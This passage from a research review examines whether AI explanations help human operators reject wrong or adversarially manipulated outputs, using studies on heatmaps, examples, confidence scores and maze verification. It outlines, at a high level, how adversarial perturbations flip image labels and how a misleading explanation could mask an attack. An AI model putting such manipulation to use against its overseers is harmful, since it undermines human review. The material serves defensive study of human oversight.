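| Discrimination (d′) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.56 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Discrimination barely changed, but people became much more willing to accept advice, which improved their decisions because the model was right three times out of four. If people kept following and overriding advice at the same rates, the fuller display would produce better decisions until about 53% of the advice was wrong, and worse decisions beyond that point. If an attacker made all of the advice wrong, people would override about 35% of it instead of 44%.

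The fuller display combined explanations with separate assessments, so its benefits and harms can't all be attributed to the explanations. Adding explanations alone raised accuracy to 63.9%, and adding separate assessments alone raised it to 63.1%. Across all four groups, explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People shown explanations also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but that difference could easily have been chance. Separate assessments more clearly reduced overriding of wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

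That damage occurred when the two assessments agreed. Showing people the agreement cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing people the disagreement made almost no difference (46.2% and 46.7%). Agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers had kept the model's accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they weren't independent opinions. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, much as they would treat a stated reason under this view.

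### Opposing effects on manipulated inputs

Matschak and colleagues ran one of the few experiments in which researchers caused the AI's mistakes by altering its inputs. They trained a model to classify whether a used car was worth more or less than $15,000. Because the model was 98% accurate, they used adversarial attack techniques to make it fail on some cars. They chose cases so that participants saw it fail half the time, which made its advice no more accurate than random guessing.

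The 200 participants each classified 12 cars and could change their answers after seeing the AI's advice. About half also saw SHAP explanations of how much each feature had contributed to the advice. Nobody was told whether their answers were right. On average, people gave up a right answer for wrong advice about once and corrected a wrong answer by following right advice 0.6 times, so the AI's advice did more harm than good.

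After the task, participants rated how transparent, competent and responsible for the outcome the AI was. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how these ratings related to giving up right answers. A positive number in the table means people who found the AI more transparent gave up more right answers.

| Link between perceived transparency and giving up right answers | Estimate |
|---|---|
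| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The direct link is consistent with the idea that people who understand an AI will catch its mistakes. But those people also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with accepting more wrong advice. Together, these indirect links outweighed the direct one. Perceived transparency also had a positive total association with correcting wrong answers (0.174), although none of the separate links was significant for that outcome.

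These figures support the proposed mechanisms, but they don't prove that explanations caused people to accept more wrong advice. The researchers randomly assigned explanations but not attitudes, so people who were already inclined to defer to the AI may have rated it as more transparent, competent and responsible. Seeing explanations made people rate the AI as modestly more transparent (0.192). The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was only 0.105, which in a sample of 200 could well be chance.

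The experiment also differs from a real attack because the researchers wanted mistakes that were clear enough for people to identify, whereas an attacker would usually want mistakes that people miss.

These experiments support the view that explanations often raise acceptance of right outputs without improving rejection of wrong ones. The evidence that explanations make rejection of wrong outputs worse is weaker, and the effect seems to depend on the task. Explanations reduced rejection on Bansal's beer reviews and law school questions but not on the book reviews, and in the used-car study the effect of written explanations alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

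### What the pooled studies can and cannot show

Meta-analyses combine results from many experiments, so they can detect effects that a single experiment would miss. They usually express results as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.2 means a difference of two points.

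Schemmer and colleagues combined 11 comparisons (999 observations) between people who saw an AI's advice with explanations and people who saw the advice alone. The average effect on accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so it could be slightly harmful, zero or modestly helpful. Results varied a good deal between experiments, and they estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74.

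Schemmer's team counted confidence scores as explanations, and two of the 11 comparisons, with about a fifth of the total weight, tested only those scores. Bansal's experiments are not in this average because everyone in them who had the AI's help also saw a confidence score, so the team could not count any group as seeing advice alone.

The individual studies in this meta-analysis show why a gain in accuracy is hard to interpret. The largest gain (1.36) came from a study in which people chose insulin doses with the help of similar cases, but people who saw explanations in that study also agreed with the AI more often overall. Buçinca and colleagues found a counterexample to the view that explanations only increase agreement. When people judged the fat content of meals from photographs, examples helped them identify the AI's mistakes, although they preferred and trusted explanations based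 on rules.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) is broader, covering 370 results from 106 experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people working with an AI against people working alone, and against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Advice with explanations against advice alone | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
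| Schemmer and colleagues | Advice with explanations against no AI | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person and AI, with explanations, against person alone | 0.62 | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person and AI, without explanations, against person alone | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.78 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person and AI, with explanations, against the better of the two alone | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
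| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person and AI, without explanations, against the better of the two alone | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |

AI advice clearly helped people, but explanations made little difference to how much it helped. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. But their figures mostly compare different experiments, and those with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Schemmer's figure of 0.07 isolates the effect of explanations better because both groups had AI advice on the same task.

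People's own ability at the task mattered more. When they were better than the AI, adding its advice improved their performance by 0.46 over working alone. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits Bansal's explanation of the book review results, where people already found most of the AI's mistakes easy to recognise.

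The largest comparison of AI advice with and without explanations is Haag's (2026) *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It draws on 27 articles, three times as many as Schemmer's team used, and its comparisons with AI advice alone include 7,706 participants. Explanations improved task performance only slightly. The real benefit may be even smaller, because studies with a higher risk of bias from their design or reporting tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it scored features, showed examples or described how a different input would have changed the output.

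In a more recent analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the comparison was with people who had no AI, so the larger gain could come from better systems, different tasks or a greater willingness to follow good advice. The researchers treat the result as exploratory.

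None of these averages measures how often people reject wrong outputs. A meta-analysis of accuracy would count the invented operator with 100 outputs as a success, even though that operator stopped half as many mistakes with explanations as without. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that people accept more right outputs and more wrong ones, with the two changes cancelling out. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) warn that overall accuracy can hide rare errors with very serious consequences, as in radiology.

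In a review of saliency maps, Müller considered the AI's right and wrong outputs separately. When people had to classify the image themselves, the maps helped mostly where the AI was right.

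## The view that explanations help only when they make checking easier

The first two views differ on what people conclude from an explanation. On the third view, people often don't examine the explanation at all, because doing so takes about as much effort as the task itself. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an output partly by weighing the effort of checking against what they would gain by being right. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes the answer much easier to verify.

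This view could explain why Bansal and colleagues found so little benefit from explanations. The beer reviews in their study were easy to judge without help, and reading an argument about a law school question takes roughly as much work as answering it.

### Weighing the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this choice in words, but simple arithmetic captures the main idea. Let p be the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, V the value of a right answer and C the cost of checking. Suppose, for simplicity, that a person who checks always ends up with the right answer. Accepting without checking is then worth pV on average, and checking is worth V − C. Checking is the better choice when

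C < (1 − p)V

Without an explanation, a person may have to do the whole task to check the output. An explanation changes the person's choice only if it lowers C from above (1 − p)V to below it.

In an invented example, a person has to find the way out of a maze. A right answer earns 50 cents, and the person thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, so checking gains 10 cents on average. The costs below are what the person would pay to avoid the effort.

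| Maze | What the AI shows | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Answer only | 3 cents | Check |
| Easy | Answer and highlighted path | 2 cents | Check |
| Hard | Answer only | 25 cents | Accept |
| Hard | Answer and highlighted path | 6 cents | Check |
| Hard | Answer and written directions | 22 cents | Accept |

The path matters only in the hard maze, and even there written directions don't save enough effort to matter. If a right answer earned 1 cent, checking would gain only 0.2 cents, and the person would do better in every row to accept the answer without checking. People differ in how much they mind effort, so an experiment would show a gradual shift rather than everyone switching at once.

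### Five maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions on 731 online workers. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the real one. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of unaided people in pilot tests. Its mistakes represented ordinary errors, not attacks. They defined overreliance as choosing the AI's exit when it was wrong, which a person guessing at random would do 25% of the time.

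The main explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the AI's exit. The path was valid when the AI was right but went through a wall when the AI was wrong, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the mistake. Participants practised with feedback and then took the test without it.

The first experiment varied the difficulty of the mazes. People who saw only the AI's answer overrelied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The table shows how much lower overreliance was among people who also saw the path. The figures are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, not percentage points.

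| Maze size | Reduction in overreliance with the path | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 (easy) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 (medium) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 (hard) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Only in the hard mazes was the reduction clearly above zero. The researchers had expected one in the medium mazes too.

The second experiment made the explanation harder to use. The researchers gave 170 new people written directions ("left, up, right") and compared them with the people who had seen highlighted paths. Overreliance was higher with written directions in both medium and hard mazes. It was about the same as when people saw only the AI's answer, which counts against the idea that any stated reason makes people more willing to accept an output.

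The third experiment made mistakes more obvious in the hard mazes. For 16 people, the path stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, it turned blue from that point on, and nobody in this group accepted a wrong answer. But each person saw only about three wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting them could be several percent or more. The blue path also nearly labelled the AI's mistakes, and a real system that could detect its mistakes this way could correct them.

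In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher, and the highlighted path again reduced overreliance.

The fifth experiment measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find how many credits each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

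These results fit the theory well, but they come from a task that suits it. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the answer highlighted. They stopped early because the effects looked small, and suggest the reason was that people could easily skim even the longer passages. That fits the theory, but the mazes are still the only task in which they showed the effect.

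### Why a path can be checked and a heatmap usually can't

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper compares mazes to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Finding the way out of a maze may mean exploring every dead end, but checking a given path takes only one pass along it.

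Anyone can check the AI's path against the maze itself. A valid path begins at the start, crosses no walls and ends at the proposed exit. Anyone who follows such a path knows that the exit is right, even if the AI is usually unreliable. An attacker can't draw a valid path to a false exit, because none exists. But a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the exit is wrong, since a valid route to it might exist elsewhere.

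A heatmap provides no comparable way to check the AI's answer. If it highlights the head of a bird the AI has labeled a lorikeet, the viewer still has to know what a lorikeet's head looks like to check the label, and someone who knows that can check it from the photograph alone.

Fok and Weld accept that a heatmap sometimes reveals a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They think this rarely helps, because AI systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A right answer can also come with a bad explanation, and a person who spots the flaw still has to solve the problem from scratch.

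Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let people check the AI's answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Einstein was born, but a reader would need more than one highlighted sentence from a film review to confirm that the whole review is positive. Unlike the first view, this one doesn't require an explanation to reflect how the AI reached its answer. A valid path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way.

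Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when shown just the AI's answer and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the results themselves after they were public. They also compared overall performance, not how often people rejected wrong outputs.

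### Explanations and sources from language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving people reasons separately from the effect of giving them a way to check. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a prepared answer from a fictional language model. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with a generated rationale, links to sources, both or neither.

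| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. Discrimination (d′) starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, while sources mainly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Even with sources, people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

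Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Part of that gap may be because more careful people chose to click. The links were also real and mostly accurate, and an attacker's might not be.

Some explanations contained visible contradictions. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. But they accepted about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so the contradictions did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions,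 so differences between the questions may also have contributed to the gap.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) interprets Kim's results as evidence that making an answer easier to check differs from making it look more authoritative. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives an example of explanations making answers look more authoritative. Its participants followed an AI's predictions more often with neutral written explanations than without them.

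People don't always check an AI's output, even when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants could see the evidence for an AI's fact-checking verdicts with one click, and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They relied on the evidence throughout, but used it less when the AI also gave a written explanation.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in an AI's recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed when a recommendation broke a requirement in their own instructions. Only one noticed a factual error, which was more work to find because it required consulting a source. In the main experiment, with 180 people, participants accepted more faulty recommendations unchanged if the AI had first asked about their preferences.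 The mistakes were no harder to check, but these participants spent less time reviewing the answers.

### Making people think before they accept

If people skip checks to save effort, a designer can make skipping harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing functions. One made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one showed it only if they clicked a button.

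The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and its mistakes were ordinary recognition errors. Everyone who had the AI's help could also see an explanation giving each replacement's carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

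| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Explanation with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people using these designs still did much worse than people without AI on meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right. The study doesn't show whether explanations contributed to the improvement, because no group used a forcing design without explanations.

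People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A hospital that picked its software by user satisfaction might therefore reject the design that prevents the most mistakes. The forcing designs significantly improved people's ability to choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement only among those who enjoy effortful thinking.

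### Learning from feedback

People may also check more effectively once they have learned where an AI tends to fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, based on a reanalysis of the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. They looked at whether participants learned the right answer during the task (outcome feedback).

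The researchers compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. In studies with explanations, feedback made an estimated difference of 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. It made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

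This evidence is suggestive but weak. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them compared people who received it with people who didn't. Bansal's experiments supply 36 of the 98 results with feedback. In those experiments, people and the AI were about equally good, which makes it easier for the combination to beat both. Confidence scores also helped about as much as explanations. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for other features of the studies, but the analysis measures overall performance, not rejection of wrong outputs.

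Feedback also has to arrive. A security analyst who dismisses a real intrusion may not find out for months, if ever.

### What this view predicts for attacks

On this view, explanations won't help against attacks that people can easily see through, such as the mislabelled panda, because a glance is already enough to check the output.

When people can't see the right answer, as with two similar dog breeds, checking takes a lot of effort and they will tend to accept the output. An explanation should help only if it points to something they can verify independently. Heatmaps usually don't do this, but feature lists sometimes do. In the earlier example of the altered lactate value, the list would show the clinician which measurement to compare with the laboratory report first. That check would detect an attack that changed only the patient's record, but not one that also changed the report.

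The formula also suggests that rare attacks are especially hard to stop. An attack raises the AI's true error rate, but operators keep acting on their old estimate until somebody notices the attack. If the person in the hard maze believed the AI was right 99% of the time, they would expect to gain only half a cent by checking, so even spending 6 cents to follow the highlighted path wouldn't be worthwhile. Following the path would be worthwhile only if a right answer were worth more than $6.

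## Whether saliency maps help people catch adversarial images

The lorikeet experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) and *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) come closest to testing whether heatmaps help people catch adversarial images.

In Folke's study, saliency maps made people much better at predicting a classifier's mistakes. But in Nguyen's study, explanations made little difference to how often people rejected wrong labels on attacked pictures of everyday objects, and some explanations made people accept more wrong labels on attacked pictures of dogs. Both teams used ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer classifiers.

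### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

Folke's team had found in earlier work that people tend to assume an AI sees a picture the way they do. That assumption fails for natural adversarial images, which the classifier gets wrong even though people recognize them correctly. The team wanted to know whether explanations would help people anticipate such mistakes, which they considered a prerequisite for vetoing them.

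The experiment used three photographs of each of 30 kinds of object: one that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly, an ordinary photograph that it mislabelled, and a natural adversarial image that it mislabelled. Participants had to guess which of two labels the classifier had given. When the classifier was wrong, the options were its label and the true one, such as "breastplate" and "accordion" for one photograph of an accordion. When it was right, the options were the true label and the label the classifier was most likely to confuse with it.

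The 160 participants were in four groups of 40, which saw no explanation, a saliency map, example photographs, or both a map and examples. To make a map, the researchers covered parts of the photograph with 1,000 random masks, one at a time, and recorded the probability the classifier still gave its label. They averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left this probability high. The examples were four photographs, two for each label. The researchers looked for sets that would lead a computer model of a human learner to pick the classifier's label with a probability above 80%.

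The paper reports its results as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct prediction. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). For natural adversarial images without an explanation, the log-odds were −1.06, a probability of 26%. A saliency map raised the log-odds by 1.01 to −0.05, a probability of 49%. The table converts all the results to probabilities for a typical participant.

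| Classifier's label | No explanation | Saliency map | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, natural adversarial image | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Wrong, ordinary image | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Right, ordinary image | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

Without explanations, people did much worse than chance at predicting the classifier's mistakes, because they usually expected it to give the true label. Saliency maps corrected much of this, but people who saw a map still predicted only 49% of the adversarial mistakes, which is close to chance when there are only two options.

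But they were not simply guessing, since they still predicted 95% of the classifier's correct labels. Expecting the true label is roughly equivalent to accepting the output, so these figures can also be used to calculate d′, a measure of how well people told correct outputs from incorrect ones. For natural adversarial images, d′ rises from 1.27 without explanations to 1.58 with saliency maps, but falls to 0.82 with examples. The maps helped people tell the classifier's mistakes from its successes, as the first view predicts. The examples made people expect more mistakes on all images, including those the classifier got right.

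That difference matters when most outputs are right. If all the mistakes were ordinary ones, saliency maps would increase the total number of right predictions only if the classifier was wrong on more than about 14% of images, and examples would do so only if it was wrong on more than about 66%.

Folke and colleagues write that the improvement on adversarial images was about four times larger for saliency maps than for examples, but their published coefficients, 1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples, give a ratio of 2.2. The gains were 23 percentage points with maps and 10 with examples.

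The larger problem with applying this experiment to operators is that no participant had to reject an output. Participants didn't know which label the classifier had given, and the map was a clue to it. An operator would see the label "breastplate" next to a photograph of an accordion and could reject it immediately, with or without a map.

### Accepting or rejecting labels on attacked images

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 320 people online and gave them the operator's task, judging labels that a ResNet-34 had assigned to pictures. Of the participants, 161 saw pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, about half of which are man-made objects. The other 159 saw pictures from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

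For each collection, the researchers prepared three equal sets of photographs, 450 in total: some the classifier labelled correctly, some it mislabelled by ordinary error, and some it mislabelled because of an attack. The attack adjusted each photograph in 40 small steps and could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers used a fairly strong attack because weaker ones mostly stopped working once they saved the photograph as a JPEG.

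Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence score. One group in each experiment saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of the following:

- **Grad-CAM:** the most common kind of saliency map.
- **Extremal perturbation:** a saliency map of the small areas that raise the label's score most when the rest of the picture is hidden.
- **Salient-object map:** a heatmap from a separate program that finds the main object in a picture, whatever the classifier did.
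- **Nearest examples:** the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label.

Participants practised on five images with feedback, then judged 40 without it. Ten of the 40 were easy checks used to exclude inattentive participants. Participants did not know which images the researchers had attacked. Before each question, every participant saw a short definition of the predicted label and three random photographs of it. Even the group given only confidence scores therefore saw some examples, so the experiment tests what the nearest examples add to random ones.

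The table shows the results for ImageNet. The figures for right labels and ordinary errors come from the paper's appendix, and those for attacked images are calculated from the accuracies and numbers of judgements listed there. The last column compares how often people accepted right labels with how often they accepted wrong labels on attacked images.

| Shown with the confidence score | Right labels accepted | Ordinary errors rejected | Attacked images rejected | d′ for attacked images |
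|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 60.8% | 71.0% | 1.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 69.9% | 1.76 |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 74.8% | 1.78 |
| Salient-object map | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.7% | 1.56 |
| Nearest examples | 89.3% | 63.3% | 75.1% | 1.92 |

Nearest examples did best in every column. They were useful when the wrong label named something that looked clearly different from the object in the image. In the lorikeet example, the bird was a bee-eater and lacked the blue and orange pattern visible in the lorikeet photographs. A heatmap that highlighted the bird did not show this difference.

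The gain on attacked images was small, though. Nearest examples were four points ahead of confidence scores alone, and Grad-CAM was about one point behind. Each group made roughly 300 judgements of attacked images, so a difference of less than about seven points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance, even if every judgement were independent.

On dogs, the explanations did more harm than good.

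| Shown with the confidence score | Right labels accepted | Ordinary errors rejected | Attacked images rejected | d′ for attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.1% | 41.7% | 68.4% | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.9% | 39.5% | 64.8% | 1.15 |
| Extremal perturbation | 79.0% | 32.5% | 58.6% | 1.02 |
| Salient-object map | 71.2% | 46.2% | 67.2% | 1.00 |
| Nearest examples | 79.6% | 33.0% | 58.2% | 1.03 |

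People rejected attacked images most often when they saw only the confidence score. Extremal perturbation and nearest examples each reduced rejection by about ten points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Grad-CAM reduced it by less than four points, which could easily be due to chance. Discrimination got slightly worse. The main change with the three genuine explanations was that people accepted more labels of every kind, as the second view predicts.

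The attack had usually changed the label to a similar breed, in one case from collie to Shetland sheepdog. The heatmaps highlighted the dog's face, which seems a sensible place to look. The nearest examples showed dogs of the wrong breed that looked almost identical to the one in the image. Because these examples were chosen for their similarity, they were the ones most likely to mislead people.

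### The best display in normal use was the worst under attack

Nguyen and his co-authors also estimated how accurate people would be on unaltered dog photographs if right and wrong labels appeared in their natural proportions, with most labels right. People shown nearest examples would get 82.9% right, compared with 76.5% for people shown only confidence scores. Software that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% and rejected the rest would get 81.1% right without human help. Nearest examples were the only display that helped people beat that rule.

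Nearly all of this advantage came from accepting correct labels. The classifier labels about 71% of the dog photographs correctly with high confidence, and nearest examples raised acceptance of those labels from 86.7% to 97.5%. They also lowered rejection of ordinary errors at every level of confidence. An organisation that tested the displays only on ordinary photographs would therefore choose nearest examples, although people who saw those examples rejected the fewest attacked images.

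One remedy is to show examples for more than one label. *PCNN* describes a method that compares a picture with training photographs from several of the classifier's most probable classes. In its user study, this display reduced overreliance compared with showing examples from the top class only. A person who sees both collies and Shetland sheepdogs can look for the difference between them. The study didn't test resistance to attack, and the method wouldn't help if an attack pushed the true label out of the top few.

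### A map that ignored the classifier

The salient-object map contained no information about how the classifier had reached its label. Participants didn't know this, because the instructions told them, in the same words used for the genuine saliency maps, that it showed the regions that had led the AI to its guess.

On unaltered dog photographs, people who saw this map rejected 37.3% of all labels, compared with 33.3% for people who saw only the confidence score and 26.7% for those who saw extremal perturbation. Those who saw this map caught more ordinary errors than any other group but also accepted the fewest correct labels. Nguyen's team suggests that people distrusted the AI because the map covered the dog's whole body or even irrelevant parts of the picture. People seem to have become more sceptical of all labels, right or wrong, when the AI's apparent reason looked poor.

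This map would have ranked above every genuine explanation on ordinary errors with dog images if a study had counted only the mistakes people rejected. On adversarial dog images, it did about as well as no map (67.2% versus 68.4%).

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that maps unrelated to the classifier can also make people worse at predicting its decisions. A saliency map can therefore look more useful than it is when it is compared only with an uninformative map. A group shown no map is a fairer baseline for evaluating an operator's display.

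### Why the rejection rates may be too high

The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images in Nguyen's pool, although it gets about 73% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67% overall. All five dog groups scored lower, between 57% and 62%. The ImageNet groups scored between 72% and 76%.

This mix helped collect many judgements of wrong labels, but it gave people more reason to be suspicious than most operators have. In a workplace where attacks are rare, people would probably reject a smaller share of them.

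Confidence scores might also have been more useful in this study than they would be against a real attack. The researchers balanced the attacked images across three levels of confidence, as they had the unaltered ones. Among the mistakes on unaltered images, a third had a confidence below 30%, a third between 40% and 60%, and a third at 80% or above. A low score gives people a reason to reject a label, but an attacker would usually try to produce a high one.

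Results for ordinary errors show how much the confidence score could matter. People who saw only this score rejected 67.0% of the classifier's low-confidence mistakes on dogs but 25.9% of its high-confidence ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 78.6% and 43.2%. Some of the high-confidence mistakes were probably also harder to recognise, so the score may not explain the whole gap.

Every group saw confidence scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores protected people from attacks. The group that saw confidence scores alone did best on attacked images of dogs, but this shows only that none of the explanations improved on the scores.

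Screening participants may also have raised the rejection rates. In the dog experiment, five of the ten attention checks were attacked photographs with clearly wrong labels. Participants needed at least eight right answers to stay in the study, so everyone included had rejected at least three of those five.

Attacked images were also easier to reject than ordinary errors in both collections, perhaps because many of the ordinary errors were not clear mistakes. The researchers examined medium-confidence ImageNet errors that people shown nearest examples had accepted, and judged the official label debatable in about 63% of them. For example, a picture of a spider on its web was officially labeled "spider web", so accepting "spider" counted as overreliance.

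### Whether expertise helps

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five saw Grad-CAM maps and six saw nearest examples.

| Shown to experts | Unaltered images judged correctly | Attacked images rejected | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 67.3% (70 of 104) | 69.6% (32 of 46) | 68.0% |
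| Nearest examples | 78.4% (91 of 116) | 73.4% (47 of 64) | 76.7% |

These experts did no better than the other participants, who scored 72.6% overall with Grad-CAM and 76.1% with nearest examples. A person can understand how a saliency map works without knowing what a barracouta looks like. But the samples are tiny, especially for attacked images, and no experts worked with confidence scores alone, so the results can't show whether either explanation helped them.

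Knowledge of the object should matter more than knowledge of the method, but the evidence on this is thin. In the main experiment, participants said before each question whether they knew the predicted category. On ImageNet, they were between 0.5 and 6.4 points more accurate when they said they did. On dogs, their accuracy was almost the same whether or not they said they knew the breed. Someone who has heard of a Shetland sheepdog may still be unable to tell it from a collie, and the study didn't include people who could, such as breeders or vets.

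### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results differ partly because their tasks did. Folke's participants had to work out what the classifier would do, so a map of what had influenced it was directly relevant, whereas Nguyen's had to decide what was in the picture. This fits fairly well with Müller's review, where saliency maps helped with the AI's mistakes mostly when people had to attend to the AI. Of the 47 reviewed studies that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect on at least one measure, so a conflict between two studies is not unusual.

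The difference in task also helps explain why saliency maps beat examples in Folke's study while examples beat saliency maps on ImageNet in Nguyen's. Knowing which part of the picture a classifier relied on helps people predict its answer, whereas seeing a tench helps them judge whether the label "tench" is correct. The examples also differed. In Folke's study, the researchers selected examples from both possible labels to point towards the classifier's answer, while Nguyen's examples came only from the predicted label.

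The studies also used different kinds of images. Folke and colleagues suspect that saliency maps help people catch natural adversarial images because the classifier tends to rely on strange features in them, which a map can show. The attacks in Nguyen's study often changed a label to a similar one, and the map still highlighted a plausible part of the right object. A map that highlights a dog's face doesn't reveal such an attack, even if the map is accurate. An attacker who also controlled the map could make it look even more plausible.

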